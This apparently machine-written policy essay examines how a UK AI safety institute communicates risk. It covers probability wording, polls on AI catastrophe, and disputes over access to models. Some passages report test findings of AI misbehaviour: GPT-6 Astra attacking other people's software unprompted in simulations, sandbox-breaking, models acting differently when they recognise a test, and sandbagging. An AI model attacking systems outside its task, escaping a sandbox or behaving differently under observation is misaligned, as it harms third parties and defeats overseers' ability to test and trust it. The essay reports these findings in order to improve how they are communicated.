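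In 2014 the same three researchers and Michael Smithson published a much larger version of the study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so the problem is evidently not limited to English. Numerical ranges beside the words again brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the phrases apart.

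Bonnie Wintle and colleagues found much the same for intelligence language in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). They showed 924 people statements that used the American intelligence services' official phrases for probability. When readers saw the words alone, an average of 32% of their interpretations matched the official numerical range. The figure rose to 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, made little difference, presumably because few people used them.

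Officials sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will cause the public to trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In one version, some participants read that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Others read the same figure with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, and others read that there was some uncertainty and the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". One experiment repeated an earlier one on a national sample, using methods registered in advance, and another ran in a live article on the BBC News website.

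People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and most of that fall came from the verbal version. The numerical range reduced trust little or not at all, even though it was wide enough that the drop in unemployment could have been either trivial or impressive. A plausible explanation is that readers can see from a range that somebody has worked out how wrong the figure might be, whereas a vague caveat leaves them to imagine it.

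These results apply only partly to AI. Statisticians can calculate a margin of error for unemployment from the size of their survey, and AISI can do the same for a cheating rate. Nobody can calculate one for the chance that AI escapes human control, so a range for that chance would look the same to readers but have a much weaker basis. The severity of the outcome may also affect how readers interpret the wording. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it described a more severe outcome.

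For findings that come from counting, it is fairly clear that an institute should print the range next to the phrase every time, not in an appendix.

### "Highly unlikely" in 2023

The UK government's 2023 paper *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* states in its summary that many experts see an existential threat from AI as "highly unlikely". It reproduces the probability yardstick near the end, after more than 130 numbered paragraphs, and does not explain where in the paper the yardstick applies.

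If it applies to the summary, many of the experts put the chance of an existential threat at 10–20%. The paper defines existential risk as human extinction or the collapse of society. For comparison, the UK government's internal assessment of national risks generally includes an event if it has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). A 10% chance spread evenly over a century comes to about 1 in 950 a year, or roughly 100 times that threshold. Few people would think experts had more or less dismissed such a danger.

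This is probably not what the paper meant. According to paragraph 87, many experts see "very low likelihood and few plausible routes" to such an outcome. "Very low likelihood" isn't a yardstick phrase, and it sounds closer to a remote chance, which would be 5% or less. The paper does seem to use the yardstick for some of its own judgements, such as that frontier models are "almost certain" to improve. But the phrase about existential risk summarises other people's opinions, and the paper does not report that anyone asked them for a percentage. It also gives no time period, and a 10% chance by 2030 would be far more alarming than a 10% chance by 2200.

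Some readers surely took "highly unlikely" to mean practically zero, and official usage encourages that reading. Britain's lowest terrorism threat level means that an attack is "highly unlikely", according to Q Radio's *How the UK's terror threat levels work*. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that, when planning for emergencies, the government considers the worst plausible version of each risk after discounting "highly unlikely" variations. Discounting everything with a 10–20% chance would be poor emergency planning, so the phrase presumably means a smaller probability there.

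The experiments suggest, however, that the average reader would not go as low as zero. Readers tend to assign such phrases higher probabilities, especially when the outcome is severe, and the officials who designed the yardstick tried to match its ranges to how people ordinarily understand the phrases. So the paper may have reassured some readers too much and alarmed others more than intended. Accounts of the official scale also vary. The Record described "highly unlikely" as 5–25% in an article on the National Risk Register, the public version of the government's risk assessment.

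The same paper handled another disagreement much better. It reported that the experts consulted expected the first artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as people at most intellectual tasks, at dates from 2025 to 2070, or never, and noted that this was not a representative survey. Readers can see how far apart these experts are and how much to rely on the figures. The same experts could have been asked for a percentage and a date for existential risk, and the range of their answers printed.

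### "Realistic possibility" in 2026

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a report on frontier AI in September 2026. For the short to medium term, the report found "broad consensus" among experts on the "realistic possibility" of catastrophic AI risk, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. On the yardstick, a "realistic possibility" is a chance of 40% to just under 50%, but in ordinary English the phrase can mean any chance that a sensible person would not rule out.

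This sentence is hard to express as a percentage. A risk is already a possibility, so a "possibility of risk" is a possibility of a possibility, and "short to medium term" could mean two years or fifteen. The "broad consensus" among experts is only that the possibility is realistic. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and one who puts it at 45% could both sign the sentence, which makes consensus easier to reach but less informative.

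Another sentence in the report is much clearer. It describes a "realistic possibility" that superintelligent AI, which would exceed people at almost all important intellectual tasks, will emerge within five years. The outcome is fairly definite, there is a deadline, and a reader who knows the yardstick can put a figure on the probability. Yet NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* reported a "realistic possibility" that humans might lose control of such machines in that time. The researchers had used the phrase for the arrival of superintelligence. They wrote that control "could disappear" if AI systems devised plans that institutions could not evaluate and acted faster than organisations could respond.

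The difference may be large. Suppose the chance of superintelligence within five years is 45%, and the chance of losing control of it in that time, if it arrives, is 20%. The chance of both is 45% × 20%, or 9%, so moving the phrase from one event to the other multiplies the reported risk by five. The 20% is invented, but whatever the real figure, the chance of losing control of superintelligence can't be greater than the chance of it arriving. If the report had printed "40–50%" after the phrase, the reporter would have had to notice which event the figure belonged to.

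Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, published an explanation of phrases such as "realistic possibility" because it used them in its Twitter updates on the war in Ukraine. British readers could have learnt the official meanings from that explanation, but they would still need to know whether the Turing Institute was using the same scale.

### Should anyone put a number on catastrophe?

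Printing a percentage is easy advice to follow when testers have run a model 475 times. It is much harder for an event that has never happened, on which experts are far apart. There is no base rate, meaning no record of how often similar events occurred in the past. People have published numbers anyway:

| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of AISI | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date | About 50% |
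| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI wipes out humanity | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| MIT panel of 272 experts | Catastrophic harm, for each of 18 types of risk | 2030 | Over 10% |
| Forecasting tournament, subject experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
| Forecasting tournament, skilled general forecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the MIT study, published in June 2026. Experts from 37 countries rated 24 types of risk anonymously over three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. For them, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina would qualify because it cost more than $100 billion, so this panel's 10% and Hubinger's 10% are about very different events. The last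 two rows come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates still differed by a factor of about eight.

The argument for numbers is that decisions imply them anyway. A government that lets companies release stronger models is acting as though the risk is small enough to accept, even if nobody has written down a figure. Numbers also show how much people disagree. Irving and a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 0.38% could both call it "possible", and readers would not learn that their estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. Finally, numbers allow comparisons. The MIT researchers asked how much cost-effective countermeasures would help, and found that every risk would fall but five would stay above 10%. A minister could learn from this where ordinary precautions are not enough.

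However, a figure looks like a measurement even when the writer says it isn't one. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, explains that he is "not claiming precision" with the 50% figure, which reflects how many fundamental questions remain open. But the magazine used the figure in the article's summary without this qualification, so it reached people who never saw his explanation.

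A deeper objection to using 50% to express ignorance is that the number depends on how one lists the possibilities. Somebody who knows nothing about a question with two answers might give each of them 50%. But if they divided the future of AI into three outcomes, in which AI never becomes smarter than people, does so safely, or does so and kills everyone, equal shares would give extinction one third. Irving offers other reasons, concerning what AI systems would need to be able to do, what they might want and how people might respond, and readers can assess those without accepting the figure.

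Averaging experts' numbers can mislead too. If six members of an eleven-person panel put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and five put it at 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 23%. If one person then switches from 1% to 50%, the median jumps to 50% while the mean rises only to 28%. An institute could truthfully report any of these figures, but none would show readers that the panel is split into two camps.

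The UK government's own advisers were wary of such exercises, and its 2023 paper calls quantitative forecasting a limited tool that often under- or overestimates technological progress and works better alongside other kinds of insight. The climate panel's guidance is stricter. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out a scale on which authors make more precise claims as knowledge improves. When scientists barely understand what drives an outcome, authors should describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. With better knowledge they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, and only near the top of the scale a probability. Current knowledge about extinction caused by AI would almost certainly rank near the bottom.

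For some decisions, the exact number does not matter much. Even the tournament's lowest figure, 0.38% by 2100, is about 5 in 100,000 a year if spread evenly, which is above the threshold for Britain's national risk assessment. The risk would not really be spread evenly, and someone who expects AI to stay weak for decades could argue that next year's share is far below the threshold. Still, even the estimate from the least worried group in the table gives the government some reason to plan for the danger. The numbers matter more for expensive decisions. Irving wants to pause AI development now, and a pause is much easier to justify at 50% than at 0.38%.

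A safety institute would therefore do better to publish the spread of experts' estimates, with the reasons on each side, than to announce its own probability of extinction. It should be more willing to give its own probabilities for outcomes it can check within a year or two, such as whether a public model will complete a certain simulated attack by a given date. After a few dozen such forecasts, anyone could check whether events it had rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. A good record would show that the institute knew how uncertain to be on the questions closest to its work, though it would not prove that the institute was right about extinction.

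### A model statement

The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, which set the rules for British intelligence analysts, contain two further requirements that would suit a safety institute. Analysts should identify what new information would change their uncertainty. They should also explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones and take into account significant differences between organisations.

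AISI's September 2026 finding about GPT-6 Astra is a good example because it is easy to misread in either direction. An institute could word it for the public as in the version below, where the test results are real but the estimate and confidence rating are invented for illustration.

> In a simulated hacking task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on other people's software in 29 of every 100 runs, compared with 6 for the previous model. Nobody had told it to attack them. The task was very hard, and internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. In an earlier version of the test, a clear ban on using the internet cut attacks from 12 in every 100 runs to fewer than 1. Astra is likely (55–75%) to do this more often than the previous model in real work of the same kind too. The testers have low confidence in this estimate because they studied only one type of task and Astra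 may have noticed that it was in a simulation. The result does not show how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI ran different tests and concluded that Astra is better aligned than the previous model. The testers would lower their estimate if they found that both models attempt such attacks equally often and Astra is just better at completing them. They would raise it if records of real use showed the same behaviour.

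The statement puts the range next to "likely", where Wintle and colleagues found that it helps. It gives the confidence rating in a separate sentence, which keeps readers from mistaking weak evidence for a low probability. The estimate covers a named model in a specific kind of work, not AI in general. The statement also gives the source and basis of the main dissent, which is more informative than "some experts disagree". Because it specifies what would change the estimate, a journalist could check six months later whether any of those things had happened.

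At about 200 words, the statement is too long for most news stories, and editors will cut it, as some cut the reservation from AISI's November letter. They are most likely to keep the first sentence, so the word "simulated" appears near its start, as part of the task description. An institute could also supply its own short version: "In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked other people's software in 29 of 100 runs, but nobody yet knows how often it would do so in real use." The reservation is half of that sentence, so an editor who removed it would know they were doing so.

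If the institute later revised the estimate to "unlikely (25–35%)", it should explain whether the model, the test, or the testers' judgment had changed. Otherwise, the public might mistake a correction to the test for an improvement in the model.

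## What does the public believe about AI risk, and do official messages change it?

In December 2025, before AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, YouGov polled 1,287 British adults and found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. An official warning therefore reaches many people who already believe there is a danger. Pollsters seldom ask how much the public knows about it.

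### How worried people are

Several polls asked about catastrophe in September 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction above 10%. Public First polled more than 2,000 adults in each of six Western countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September. In every country, more than half saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would "destroy humanity", according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American figures, and Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* gives the French ones. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September.

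| Poll | People asked | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | 1,287 UK adults | Concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 75% |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,094 French adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 62% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

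Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it, so people's level of concern doesn't show how likely they think it is. Public First's question comes closer to asking for a probability, and 17% of Americans chose the answer that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. On the British intelligence yardstick, "almost certain" means at least 95%, far above even Geoffrey Irving's estimate of 50%, but probably few respondents had a figure in mind.

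People also worry more about misuse than about AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 American adults, reports the same order. In June, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that the most common complaints about AI were the difficulty of telling whether news was fake, cited by 81% of adults, and the use of personal data without consent, cited by 77%. People who worry about AI are therefore not necessarily worried about alignment.

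*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. These results are consistent with Politico's, since a person can like AI and still see a moderate risk of a bad outcome.

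### What people know

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs a tracker of public attitudes to data and AI. The fourth edition, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), surveyed more than 5,000 people and found universal awareness of AI but perceptions "dominated by concerns". Trendall (2024), in *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*, quoted that phrase near the top of the story. UKAuthority's *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI* used the same data but led with the 43% who expected AI to be good for society, against 33% who expected it to be bad. Both accounts are accurate, but reading one would give a poor idea of what the other reported.

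Someone can have heard of AI without knowing what it can do, so awareness alone is a weak measure of understanding. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, took a more careful approach with the Alan Turing Institute. Their survey, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), covers awareness, experience and attitudes for each of eight specific uses of AI. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the fieldwork took place in November 2024 on a probability-based panel, whose members researchers select at random. Most polls in this field use online volunteers instead.

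Even that survey measures familiarity more than understanding. None of these surveys appears to have asked whether people know that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, or that a refusal to help a burglar is not evidence of alignment.

### One country, two questions about slowing down

In September 2026, Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing AI development, because AI is already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks, and continuing it to gain "significant benefits". Forty-eight percent chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know.

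When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Evidently, many people who choose a pause over carrying on would prefer something milder if offered it. A campaigner could report that nearly half of Americans want a pause, an AI company that fewer than a third want to stop, and a senator that 77% want to slow down or stop. The comparison is imperfect because the pollsters surveyed different people, about two weeks apart, and "stop" may sound harsher than "pause".

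Support for rules depends less on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In Britain, an Opinium poll for LBC found that 69% favoured more regulation and 6% favoured less (LBC, *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*). Of the 3,513 people in the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous edition (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). In later polling for the institute, 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers (TechRound, *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*).

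This demand predates the events of 2026. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) analyses a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries, and more than four in five people in Britain, wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI.

Support for AI regulation shrinks when the question includes a trade-off that people care about. Sacchi and Buzzelli found that demand for strict rules on workplace AI fell sharply if the technology also created jobs. When Public First asked the French whether their country should accept falling behind in exchange for safer AI, 42.6% said yes and 40.2% said no. Polls that show 80% or 90% support for regulation mostly leave out such trade-offs, so ministers should expect less support for an actual bill.

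### Whom people believe

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 24% had some or a lot. Yet people may believe a warning from inside a company they distrust. Clubic reports that 49.2% of French adults thought laboratory staff who warned of extinction sincerely believed in the danger, while 25.4% thought they were marketing their products. Among those aged 25 to 34, 34.2% thought the warnings were marketing. The French AI company Mistral similarly accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition.

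The evidence on government is less direct. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (April 2025) found that people who trusted government to regulate AI were more likely to support regulation. Most respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But people can want a government body to set rules without believing everything it tells them. The large majorities for an independent regulator do not show that the public trusts AISI, which has no enforcement powers and reports to ministers. A better poll would name the institute, a university scientist, a minister and a company, and ask whose account of a failed safety test people would believe.

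### Did opinion move in 2026?

Public opinion moved a little, though less than the headlines suggested. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September, up from 36% in August and the highest share since it began asking in March. If the August and September polls each had about 1,277 respondents, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points. Quinnipiac found that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March.

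The evidence is stronger that some Americans' views have changed over several years. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. The share concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Because the comparison covers only two dates, it doesn't show how much of the rise came after July 2026.

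In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings in September. In an LBC poll, almost one in four people said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity.

That figure needs some caution because people are not very good at explaining their own habits, and some of LBC's respondents may have credited the latest news for something they were already doing. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* appeared in July, before most of the warnings, and the most common reason people gave for limiting their use was privacy and data security. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half still used AI every week by late October.

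The polls may have moved little partly because concern was already high. When three-quarters of people are worried, bad news can worry only the remaining quarter for the first time, although it could still make mildly worried people very worried. The polls also cannot isolate the effect of official messages. AISI disclosed its own incident in August, but Coxon, Hubinger and the chief executives of AI companies dominated the news in September. All of the polls predate AISI's letter of 29 November, so they don't measure the public's response to it.

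### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee similarly called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. *Big bang, low bar* replies to the *Nature* editorial, arguing that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before it deserves serious attention.

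The objection includes a factual claim, that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

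The headlines about catastrophe modestly raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

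In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all were false, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. But that experiment had only American participants, while half of those in the second were British, so a small distraction effect in Britain remains possible.

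So the simple version of the objection looks wrong, at least for people who read a few headlines once. The objection is harder to dismiss for institutions. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a ministry that assigns ten more staff to loss of control has ten fewer for something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

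The evidence is mixed on whether talk of extinction distracts from AI's current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed policy and public debate and found this claim largely unsupported, since attention to current harms had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. However, AISI and the International AI Safety Report have both focused less on bias as a risk since early 2025. Ministers cited security, not extinction, as the reason for AISI's change, but people who worry about discrimination by AI systems have still lost some official attention.

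### What other messages do

Campaigners have studied which warnings move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk ranked last.

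They offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience of an AI takeover. All three are plausible, but the study did not test them. The message ranked last may still have had an effect, because a ranking only compares messages with each other. The study also measured which slogans people preferred, not what they learnt from them. The ranking would be a poor guide for a safety institute, because an institute that found a loss-of-control problem could not reasonably report on jobs instead.

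A live event had a much larger effect than a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The change was smaller among people who already knew the subject, which suggests that newcomers were responding to arguments they had not heard before. But people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and this audience's median estimate was already as high as Irving's before the event. It is hard to say whether the event made them better informed or only more worried.

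The closest evidence on practical guidance comes from health. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) examined messages about the risks of asking chatbots for medical information. The messages lowered people's trust in chatbots but did not make them more confident about when to rely on one. Some participants drew conclusions the writers had not intended. One took an example about privacy to mean that AI could retrieve a real person's medical records, and another decided that AI could not be trusted at all. Warnings that tell people to be careful without explaining how may reduce their trust without improving their judgement.

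It would help to know whether adding a specific action fixes this, and whether the same warning works better coming from a scientist than from a minister. Hoes and Gilardi could not answer the second question with their experiments, because they rewrote every headline in the style of the New York Times.

### Panic or indifference

Officials hear two opposite objections to speaking frankly about AI risk. One is that warnings frighten people or make them give up. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, sees public concern about AI as a classic technology panic, in which people fear a technology before they have much experience with it. Chilson's evidence, reported in Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), is that a third of the people in Politico's poll had never or very rarely used AI tools.

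Using a chatbot every day to write emails, though, teaches people nothing about what an agent does with 34 hours and an internet connection, so it is not much help in judging this risk. The poll responses do not look much like panic either. Few Americans in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI completely, and the main reasons against stopping it were expected medical advances and competition with China. Respondents also asked for independent safety standards, which people who panic do not usually do.

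Fatalism is harder to rule out. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that people who saw more risk were more likely to support slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it, whereas fatalists should see no point in either. But a correlation across the whole sample could hide a fatalistic minority. Pollsters could test this by asking the 17% of Americans who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity whether they still think regulation is worthwhile.

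The other objection is that the public doesn't listen to warnings about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found little sign in 2025 that high-profile warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries that June, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. People were paying more attention by September 2026, when 69% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. But those warnings came from companies and their staff, and the polls give no reason to think that many people noticed an institute's technical report.

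### Does anyone learn from the institutes?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what readers learn from a safety institute's publications. DSIT, AISI's former parent department, now runs a Public Engagement Survey that could help fill this gap. The first results cover November 2025 to March 2026, and further editions are planned (DSIT, 2026). A few questions about AISI's reports in a later edition would show how many people had heard of them, but not what readers had understood.

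Governments and think tanks have put more effort into measuring whether people like AI. For *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), the Tony Blair Institute surveyed 3,727 British adults to find out how the government could improve public attitudes, because it feared the government would struggle to carry out its AI plans without public support. In the survey, 38% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as an opportunity. The institute recommended convincing the public of the benefits, according to Milmo's *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank* (2025). Trippenbach and colleagues want to push opinion the opposite way, but they too begin with the attitude they want people to have and look for messages that produce it.

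A writer who aims to inform people should not mind whether they become more or less worried. After reading a good account of the Trends Report, someone who believed that safeguards stop all misuse should become more worried, and someone who believed that AI agents were already copying themselves across the internet should become less worried. Average concern might not change. The account would then look like a failure in a survey that measured only trust or concern, even though both readers had learnt something.

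AISI could test this cheaply. One group would read the report's executive summary, a second the government's press release, and a third neither. All three would answer the same factual questions, such as whether testers had bypassed every system's safeguards, and whether finding no spontaneous sandbagging meant there was none. About 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect an increase in correct answers from 50% to 60%. The study would need roughly 1,200 people in total, slightly fewer than Reuters/Ipsos polled in four days.

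## Can an institute that depends on ministers and AI companies be believed?

Pollsters have not asked whether the British public trusts AISI, but there are obvious reasons for doubt. AI companies decide whether AISI sees their models, and ministers decide its budget, its remit and where it sits in government. Even if nobody falsifies a test, the public could be misled because AISI might never receive the most worrying model, or a minister might prefer not to repeat what it found.

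### The access dispute of 2026

In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By the summer, that access looked less secure. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, as the defence think tank RUSI recounts in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The US government later lifted part of the order, but Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* cited the order as evidence of how quickly a decision made abroad can change what Britain can use.

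Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, and British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Comparable American organisations received the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency received only the older Mythos 5 (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons, and the Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*).

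Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. An American official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American reviewers had already finished with the model. It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 by choice or at the government's request. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that the company gave no explanation, though Anthropic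 did say that it was working with the US government to widen access.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already disclosed the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as adding that AISI's "trusted relationships" allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". That description allows for some models to go untested, provided they are not big advances. But AISI could hardly judge for itself whether Mythos 5.1 was a big advance without testing it.

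On 12 October Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that ministers had been working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The minister named only one model that AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the White House's reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express observed, and the word "retain" did not confirm it either.

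The gap seems to have closed. AISI published results for Mythos 5.1 later that month, and it tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But AISI's access still depends on voluntary agreements, a weakness the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in May 2024 (Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*).

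### A report without the strongest model

Leaving a model out of a report on capabilities does limited damage. Many of AISI's charts in the Trends Report show only the best score to date, which another model could raise but not lower, so readers can treat the figure as a minimum. They can also estimate the error. AISI published its results for Mythos 5.1 about seven weeks after the launch. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, a chart that is seven weeks out of date will show a length about a fifth too low.

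Alignment is different, because a newer model may behave better or worse than the last one. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed far more attacks on outsiders than its predecessor, while Mythos 5.1 attempted far fewer than Mythos 5. A report without Astra would have been too reassuring and one without Mythos 5.1 too alarming, but nobody could have known that without testing those models.

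The reason for a gap also matters. If companies hold back models because they expect embarrassing results, the missing models are probably worse than the ones AISI tested. Readers can infer much less about how a model behaves if a government holds it back for national security reasons.

AISI could deal with much of this by publishing a list of the models it has tested and the ones it asked for but did not get, with the reasons if it knows them. British MPs proposed a similar step in May 2024, when they asked the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release, according to a statement carried by Wired-Gov. De Zoete's letter did this for one model. A standing list would need no new law, though ministers might find it awkward if an ally was the reason AISI did not get a model.

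### A department with two jobs

In July the Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and AISI, according to its fact sheet. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which includes a new AI Taskforce meant to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services. In September Jade Leung became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Someone who knows AISI's test results can object early to a bad plan, but the dual role also gives a senior figure at AISI a part in a strategy that AISI's findings might undermine.

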